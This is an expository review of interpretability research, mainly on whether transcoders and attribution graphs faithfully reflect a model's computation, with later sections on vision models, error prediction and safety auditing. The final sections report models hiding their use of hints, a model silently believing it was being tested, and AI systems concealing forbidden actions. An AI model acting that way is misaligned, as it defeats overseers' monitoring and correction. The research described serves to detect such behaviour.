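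Removing interference also requires choosing what the circuit should explain. Olah, Turner and Conerly point out that interference weights are real connections and that, according to one hypothesis, they cause some adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Such an input could activate two features that never occur together in ordinary text, and the connection between them would then affect the output. They think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying whether a model is aligned, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

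## Whether the replacement model computes as the original does

An attribution graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong mechanism, because its features belong to the transcoder rather than the original model. A replacement model is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it gets its results by the same steps as the original. Matching the original's outputs, or even its activations at every layer, doesn't establish this.

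*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates the problem with two sorting algorithms. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it to the front. Given 3, 1, 2, both produce 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, so an observer who saw only the contents of memory couldn't tell them apart. But given 3, 2, 1, bubble sort first produces 2, 3, 1, while selection sort reaches 1, 2, 3 in a single swap.

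In Olah's view, sparse autoencoders carry less of this risk because they don't model computation. A transcoder can have easily interpreted features and small errors on ordinary text but still compute the result differently from the original model, and the difference may appear only on unusual inputs.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens the replacement model to a model organism in biology. A finding about mice holds for people only if the two are alike in the relevant way. The paper objects that researchers call a transcoder faithful when its outputs match, which tests only behaviour. This understates the practice of Ameisen and colleagues, who train on every layer's activations and measure faithfulness by perturbing both models. But as the sorting example shows, matching internal states on a limited set of inputs isn't conclusive either.

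### A transcoder that memorises a point

Olah's toy model is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.6, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer, using inputs whose coordinates were either 0 or random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered the original units almost exactly.

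Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated point p had a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detects p and writes all of p at once:

contribution = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original layer treats every coordinate separately and has no such unit. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates also changed so that they no longer activated on p.

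The training objective favours the memorised solution because both solutions reproduce p perfectly, but the original's needs three active features and the memorised one needs only one. With the tanh penalty used for CLTs and its constant c set to 1, three features that each write a 1 have a total penalty of 3 × 0.76 = 2.28. A single feature that writes all three has a decoder of length √3 and a penalty of 0.94. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that the product of the two determined whether such features formed.

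The two solutions differ in a small example with three nonnegative coordinates, λ = 1 and b = 2. The feature for the first coordinate has the encoder (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the encoders for the other two follow the same pattern, each with 1 at its own coordinate.

| Input | Output of the original | Output of the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
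| (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | (0.55, 0.4, 0.4) |

If most inputs have at most one non-zero coordinate or are exactly p, inputs like the one in the last row are too rare to affect the average error much.

Text corpora also contain passages that recur many times, such as software licences. A transcoder feature for such a passage is faithful if the language model has also memorised the passage. If the model produces the passage with general rules instead, the feature is an artefact of training the transcoder. The feature looks the same in a graph in both cases.

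### Comparing how the two layers respond

The remedy that Olah tested uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, each of the original's first three outputs depends only on its own input. In the memorising transcoder, one feature produces all three outputs from the sum of all three inputs, so every output depends on every input:

| | Original | Memorising transcoder |
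|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 here, to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would take too long for a real model, so Olah compares how the two layers respond to a small step in a random direction. For example, a step along the first coordinate changes the original's output in proportion to (1, 0, 0) and the transcoder's in proportion to (1, 1, 1). In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three repeated coordinates remained slightly distorted.

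Olah describes the result as very preliminary and names two difficulties. A transcoder can lower the penalty without becoming more faithful by learning barely active features with large weights, because these features affect the Jacobian much more than the output. And if the original layer stores features in superposition, its Jacobian contains interference that a good explanation should leave out, so a perfect match is not the goal.

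Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared Jacobians in trained language models. They treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and compute their cosine similarity, which would be 0.58 for the pair above. For a transcoder of Gemma 3 4B, it was only about 0.3. The features that nearly copy single neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, and all the remaining features together reached about 0.05. In late layers, the model's most active neurons scored at least as high as the full transcoder, with no additional training.

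Interference in the original model's Jacobian might explain why the overall figure is low, but it doesn't easily explain why the features that are supposed to resolve superposition contribute almost nothing. The pattern was similar in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Among the features that write to the part of the residual stream that represents the sum, only neuron-like ones had strong causal effects, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Still, a Jacobian captures only the response to tiny changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well it predicts the effects of larger interventions.

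Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a replacement model computes as the original does, because the replacement can reproduce the original's outputs almost exactly while using noticeably different features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained transcoders on a model with known internal features. Their reconstruction error was 0.01, but the directions they wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, did worse, at 0.465.

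### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Ameisen and colleagues expect unfaithfulness to be limited because the transcoder is trained on varied text and must reproduce each layer's output, not just the final answer. Olah similarly argues that if a sorting program had to match another's memory after every step, it would probably have to be the same program.

This argument is weaker for a CLT than for PLTs. A CLT has to match the output of layer 5, but a feature that reads at layer 1 can write that output directly. The CLT can therefore match every intermediate state without computing any of them from the previous one.

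*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a model whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

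The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the units e and g are 1 and the others are 0, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If c changes to −1, g becomes 0 and so does i.

A CLT and PLTs trained on all 16 possible inputs both reproduced every layer's output perfectly. The PLT for the second layer learned the step the original model performs, reading only e, f, g and h. The CLT had no active features in the second layer and instead used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

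A graph built from this CLT would show a single step from the inputs to the answer. We can see that this is wrong by setting e to 0 between the two layers in the example above. The original's answer falls from 1 to 0, but the CLT's answer stays at 1 because it comes directly from a feature computed from the inputs.

The shortcut matters because people use attribution graphs to find out whether a model worked something out in stages or looked it up, and here the CLT misrepresents which of these the model did. The shortcut does no harm if the goal is only to predict the model's answers, because a single layer can compute this function correctly.

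The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because, once an early feature is active, using it in place of later features adds little to the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, adding another of length 1 for a second layer raises the total length only to √2 = 1.41. With an activation of 1, the penalty rises from 0.76 to 0.89, whereas activating a separate feature in the second layer would raise it to 1.52. Writing to nine layers gives a length of 3, not 9.

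### Shorter paths and the Copenhagen chain

CLT graphs are also easier to read because their paths tend to be shorter. Ameisen and colleagues measure path length as an average over all paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighting each path by its influence. If paths with one, two and three edges carry 20%, 50% and 30% of the influence, the average length is 2.1 edges.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT's average is shorter than the PLTs' (2.3 against 3.7) partly because the CLT merges chains of amplification. Merging them makes sense because in many transformers the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, and normalisation divides by its length. A vector of length 1 is a tenth of a stream of length 10 but only a twentieth of a stream of length 20, so later layers have to keep adding to the vector to preserve the information. The PLTs' chain of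 seven Copenhagen features may then represent one fact that the model maintains rather than seven steps. Merging also prevents a single missing feature from breaking the chain and hiding everything before it.

But in the PLT graph for this prompt, some of the Copenhagen features also activate a feature for Denmark, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

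To distinguish maintenance from a genuine step, researchers can cut the connection between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should largely survive if both layers add to the same fact independently, but fail if the later layer needs something that the earlier one computed, as with e and i in the Boolean model. A graph alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a fact that persists from layer 1 to layer 10 looks the same in it as a shortcut past the layers in between.

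### Two accounts of a software licence

Nobody knows the true circuits of a trained language model, so the evidence that CLTs skip steps there is indirect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes it as preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions to the top output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs they built up steadily with depth. We would expect this if early features had taken over work from later ones.

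The two kinds of transcoder can also support different conclusions about the same prediction. The researchers traced how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which comes from the widely used MIT software licence.

In the PLT graph, one group of late features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes verbs in the present tense. Together they make "sell" almost certain. The prediction seems to rely largely on general knowledge of grammar, with some memorised links from words in the licence. The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell", but it connects mostly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active on nearly everything. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model had simply memorised the text.

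The present-tense features were also active outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs but on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features.

This makes the PLT account more plausible but doesn't prove it. Changing the output by steering along a direction shows that later layers respond to that direction, not that the model relies on it when it recites the licence. The features also missed nine of the 20 lists. The two dictionaries came from different projects, so this particular CLT may just have happened to lack one feature. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, but it only counts features and doesn't show which circuit is right.

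Shabalin and Piotrowski measured what share of each feature's output goes to layers beyond the one it reads from, using open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The larger that share, the less the feature resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Given the Jacobian results, they suspect that the connections across layers don't follow the original's computation. However, their Jacobian tests covered only PLTs, and a feature that several layers compute together would not resemble a single neuron either.

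### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole, rather than individual claims taken from its graphs. They made the same change to the residual stream of the replacement model and the original model at one token position, with attention frozen in both, and recorded how each stream differed from an unperturbed run at each later layer. They made some changes in random directions, some along the encoder vectors of features, and others by altering an earlier feature. They consider the last kind closest to what happens in normal use.

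One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the original's stream moves by (1, 0), a replacement model whose stream moves by (0.8, 0.6) has these scores, since its error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The replacement's stream moves as far as the original's and in roughly the same direction, but it also moves by 0.6 along an axis on which the original's does not move.

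The discrepancies grow over the following layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size of the effect can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. If the replacement's stream moved by (2.4, 1.8) in the example, the cosine similarity would still be 0.8, but the error would be 5.2.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and a perturbation doubles it to (6, 8). The original model divides by the new length, 10, and gets (0.6, 0.8), the same result as before the perturbation. The local replacement model still divides by 5 and gets (1.2, 1.6), so its result doubles. If they are right, the fault is in the approximation around the prompt rather than in the features, and better transcoders would not fix it.

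PLTs were not clearly better than the CLT on this test. Their cosine similarities were about the same. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster, perhaps because errors build up more over the longer paths. The Boolean model shows that CLTs can be less faithful than PLTs, but these averages don't show that CLTs usually are.

The results give reason to doubt the many edges that nobody has tested. They don't overturn the interventions on single hypotheses, such as the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", because those measured the original model's output. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, with substantial room for improvement. An edge between nearby layers deserves more trust than a chain that runs through most of the model.

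### Proposed remedies

The most direct response to the Boolean result is to change the penalty so that it sums the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of their concatenation. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers would then count as 9 instead of 3. This may not be enough, because tanh levels off. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers would still have a penalty of only 0.96, compared with a total of 1.52 for two features that each write one of those vectors. One researcher who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers.

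Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model with a limit of five, this would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390 and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. It would rule out long shortcuts but not short ones, and it would again split a fact that persists through the whole model into several features.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead changes the training objective, adding a "bridging loss" that helps a transcoder's output fit the layers that come after it. Without this loss, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's outputs diverged more from the original's when transcoders replaced parts of it, especially the final layers. Matching the original's behaviour more closely doesn't guarantee that the replacement follows the same steps.

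Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialise the encoder vectors to the model's neuron directions, with a little noise. This raised the share of features whose encoders still resembled a neuron after training from 11% to 92%. Training also converged faster and left fewer features permanently inactive. With ordinary random initialisation, many features that didn't resemble neurons had barely moved from their starting points, at least in one of the two training setups. Shi and colleagues similarly report that sparse autoencoders whose directions stay close to random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Starting from neurons ties the features to something in the model, but it may also bring back the polysemanticity that transcoders were meant to remove.

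Sparsely connected transcoders limit the connections between features as well as the number of features active at once. Each feature can receive input only from a small, learned set of earlier features, which would also remove most interference weights. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, many features and connections made sense with about 100 connections per feature, but reconstruction was poor and many features never became active. The method still takes its attention patterns from the original model. Sparsity makes the connections easier to read but doesn't ensure that they match the original's, so the experiment needed a separate training term to keep the sparse version's activations close to those of the original.

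Two designs from 2025 replace the transcoder's features with larger units. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, each unit applies a full linear transformation instead of writing a multiple of one fixed vector. If a layer rotates part of the residual stream by 90 degrees, one such unit can represent the rotation, while a transcoder needs several features. These units reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders or skip transcoders at the same sparsity. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe a closely related design in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* and call their results incomplete. Greater accuracy leaves smaller error nodes, but the Boolean CLT had no error and still computed its output through different steps from the original. A new design therefore needs the same tests as the old one: comparing Jacobians, perturbing both models, and checking it against networks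 whose mechanisms are known.

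## Uses on image models and for detecting errors

In 2026, researchers extended transcoder-based graphs from text models to models that read or generate images. Each of these graphs covers a single input, unlike Summit's. Other researchers computed thousands of graphs and, without reading them, trained classifiers to predict from a graph's shape whether the model had made a mistake.

### A model that reads images

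In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which accepts pictures and text. A vision encoder divides each picture into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, which a 34-layer transformer processes along with the text. Yang and colleagues trained a PLT for each layer. The graphs start at the image tokens, so they don't explain what the encoder does.

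The training data consisted of 144,000 text passages, 144,000 ImageNet pictures with captions, and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. Transcoders trained on this mixture left less variance unexplained than transcoders trained on text alone, especially in the middle layers. However, Yang and colleagues tested each kind of transcoder on the type of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how well a text-only transcoder would do on pictures.

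Features on image tokens are hard to label because an image token, unlike a word, has no obvious meaning. Yang and colleagues drew heat maps of where the encoder attended, but these sometimes missed the relevant part of the picture. For a graph about a sea otter, it helped to look at how the features responded to 30 more sea otter photographs. Computing a graph took 20 minutes on one H100, and collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 GPU hours.

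In the graph for a picture of Mars, general visual features for planets feed more specific ones, which feed a late feature that represents both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. This late feature contributes most to the answer. The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither.

To test this circuit, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features for Earth, which they had found in the graph for a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to ones related to Earth. This is the same kind of evidence as the swap from Texas to California. But Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the test doesn't show how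 the original model would respond. They also judged the results by inspection.

Yang and colleagues also traced an error in which the model, shown a hand with six fingers, answered that it had five. The logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as "7". The graph contains a path from a visual feature for hands and the number five to the answer, but no feature for six objects. They suspect that the encoder fails to convey the sixth finger or that the model ignores it. The missing feature doesn't show whether either explanation is right, because the transcoder may not have learned a feature for six objects. Suppressing the hand feature in the original model would test whether it causes the answer "5".

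### An image generator with two streams

FLUX.1 is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over several steps (four in the version that *DifFRACT* mainly examines). The same network runs at every step, but its activations change as the picture emerges. In the first 19 blocks, the picture and the prompt have separate residual streams with their own MLP layers, and exchange information only through attention.

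The researchers trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in total. To handle the steps, they adjust each transcoder's input x according to the step t:

adjusted x = x × (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

Training sets the scale and shift. With an input of (2, 1), a scale of (0.5, 0) and a shift of (0, −1), the adjusted input is (2 × 1.5 + 0, 1 × 1 − 1) = (3, 0). The scale and shift differ between steps, so a feature can respond differently to the same input at another step. Without this adjustment, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

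Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not the finished picture. The frozen attention connects the two streams, so an edge can run from a word in the prompt to a feature in the picture. The picture has 1,024 positions, so the researchers sum each feature's contributions across all of them. This makes the graph about ten times smaller but can hide effects that cancel, such as contributions of 3 and −3 at two positions.

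Across 20 target features in the image stream, the text stream's share of the attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

The most informative tests compared different ways of choosing which features to suppress. FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph, text features for "stop sign" excite an image feature for red, and features for "white" inhibit it. The researchers suppressed the red feature together with three text features, which they chose either from the graph or by a simpler rule. They used eight prompts with 30 random seeds each, and an annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method produced them.

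| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so the graph's main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects. It destroyed the object in about 33 of the 240 pictures, including all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry.

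All these interventions multiplied activations by −80, so they have the same weakness as other very strong changes. Because every method used the same strength, it doesn't explain the differences between them. Unlike Yang and colleagues, the researchers replaced only the MLP layers whose features they changed.

Another experiment tested inhibition. The graph for a cat feature includes a text feature that responds to "dog" and suppresses cats. On prompts about dogs, reversing this text feature never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features did so in only one of 36 pictures. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. This suggests that the inhibitory edge is real, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the combined test used weaker changes than the separate ones.

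Errors still leave a serious gap in graphs for image features. After pruning, other features account for only 46% of the target's input that the graph tries to explain, compared with 84% in graphs for text features.

### Predicting mistakes from a graph's shape

A language model often writes out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used PLTs to compute a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features, their average influence and the density of connections, without labelling the features. A classifier then used these statistics and the probability of the model's output to predict whether the step was wrong.

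They tested it on generated Boolean expressions and arithmetic problems, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The results below are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The probes are classifiers trained on the model's average hidden state during the step.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Better of two probes |
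|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54.4% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

Even a detector with a good AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when mistakes are rare. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, or 20 in 10,000. A threshold that caught 19 of those 20 would also flag about 7,900 correct steps, or 79% of them. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier, and present it as a way to study errors.

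In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with a question. Such a system can answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. The researchers collected 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue). Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

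They merged all the features at each token, so their graphs show which tokens influenced which, but not through what concepts. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central node. A neural network trained on half the graphs then classified the other half. It was 11.53% more accurate on average than the only baseline, which was to ask the language model whether its answer was correct. This comparison is weak because the baseline had no training on labelled answers. A probe trained on the same 500 examples would be a better test of whether the graphs add anything.

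Guo and colleagues also used the graphs to improve answers. On 667 MuSiQue questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, the question's tokens influenced each other less when the answer was wrong. In early layers, they therefore strengthened attention within the question by 50% and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. But these were the same questions where they had found the pattern, and they didn't compare their changes with other ways of adjusting attention. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so the improvement doesn't confirm any particular path in the graphs.

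### Written reasoning that doesn't match the computation

A model's written reasoning can look sound and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect this with a method called CIE-Scorer. It works in four steps:

1. It selects a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
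2. It computes a small attribution graph from these tokens, and a neural network turns the graph into a vector.
3. It makes a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's hidden states at layer 15.
4. It links the sentences within each series of vectors and measures how far apart the two resulting structures are. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of Zhao and colleagues' method and that of a language model that judged the text.

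| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Zhao and colleagues' method | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0% | out of memory | 52.9% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| AQuA (maths) | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

These scores don't establish that CIE-Scorer measures a mismatch between the model's words and its computation. The annotators couldn't observe the computation, so their labels reflect signs such as a chain of reasoning that doesn't support the answer. Training adjusts the vectors to make the distance small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for the rest, so any cue that separates the two groups can increase the distance, even if it is unrelated to a mismatch.

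In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar avoided the labelling problem by training a model to hide its reasons. Their version of Gemma 3 1B answered 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained a hint and 38% when it didn't, but never mentioned the hint. When they ran the original model's cross-layer transcoders on this version, large reconstruction errors indicated where training had changed the computation, mostly in layers 20 to 23.

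However, the transcoders could not isolate the use of hints. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change, and most of that change could come from harmless differences such as answer format. Singhal and Kumar also found that the errors followed nearly the same pattern for correct and misleading hints (a correlation of 0.971). They take this as proof of a general mechanism for concealment, but we would expect a high correlation anyway if most of the change has nothing to do with hints.

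### Whether the classifier needs a true graph

A classifier can predict mistakes from a graph even if the graph misrepresents the model's mechanism. Suppose harder problems activate more features and also lead to more mistakes. A classifier could then do well by counting nodes, even if every edge were wrong. Zhao and colleagues include the number of nodes among their statistics, along with the output probability, which doesn't require a graph.

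Shuffling the edges and retraining the classifier would test whether the edges matter. If accuracy fell only from 75% to 74%, the paths would contribute almost nothing, whereas a fall to 55% would mean they contain useful information, although it could be about the transcoder's own way of computing the result. Shen and colleagues did a related test, removing the neural network that encodes each sentence's graph. Average accuracy over the four datasets fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, so the encoding helps, but this doesn't show that the graphs are faithful.

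A second control is to apply the whole procedure to a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for such networks. They compare this to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. If graphs from an untrained network predicted another model's mistakes equally well, the classifier would probably be responding to how difficult the input is.

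The mechanism matters more when a classifier has to work on new kinds of problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the signs of an error differed between tasks, and CIE-Scorer transferred poorly between maths and the other subjects. The mechanism also matters for correcting errors. Zhao and colleagues report correcting faulty reasoning by changing individual transcoder features, which is better evidence about what causes errors than a high AUROC.

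### Assessing models before release

The researchers who traced Haiku wrote on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that their methods could sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that wasn't clear from a model's responses. Anthropic says it used another tool, natural language autoencoders, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description.

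In the audit, these descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. A description is much quicker to read than an attribution graph, but it only covers what a vector represents, not which earlier steps produced it.

### The change of priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and, over the previous year, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

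Lindsey gives several reasons. Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There have also been incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have been hard to obtain, but translating activations into text has worked better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these translations, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

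Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested, in which simply steering activations had worked better than more complex methods. Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the failures that other safety methods handle badly.

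The two practical aims that Lindsey describes need different kinds of evidence. A monitor can use any signal that correlates with misbehaviour, as long as the signal remains reliable in use. Investigators who want to know why a model attacked a computer need to find the cause, which a correlation alone doesn't establish. Attribution graphs can suggest possible causes for researchers to test.
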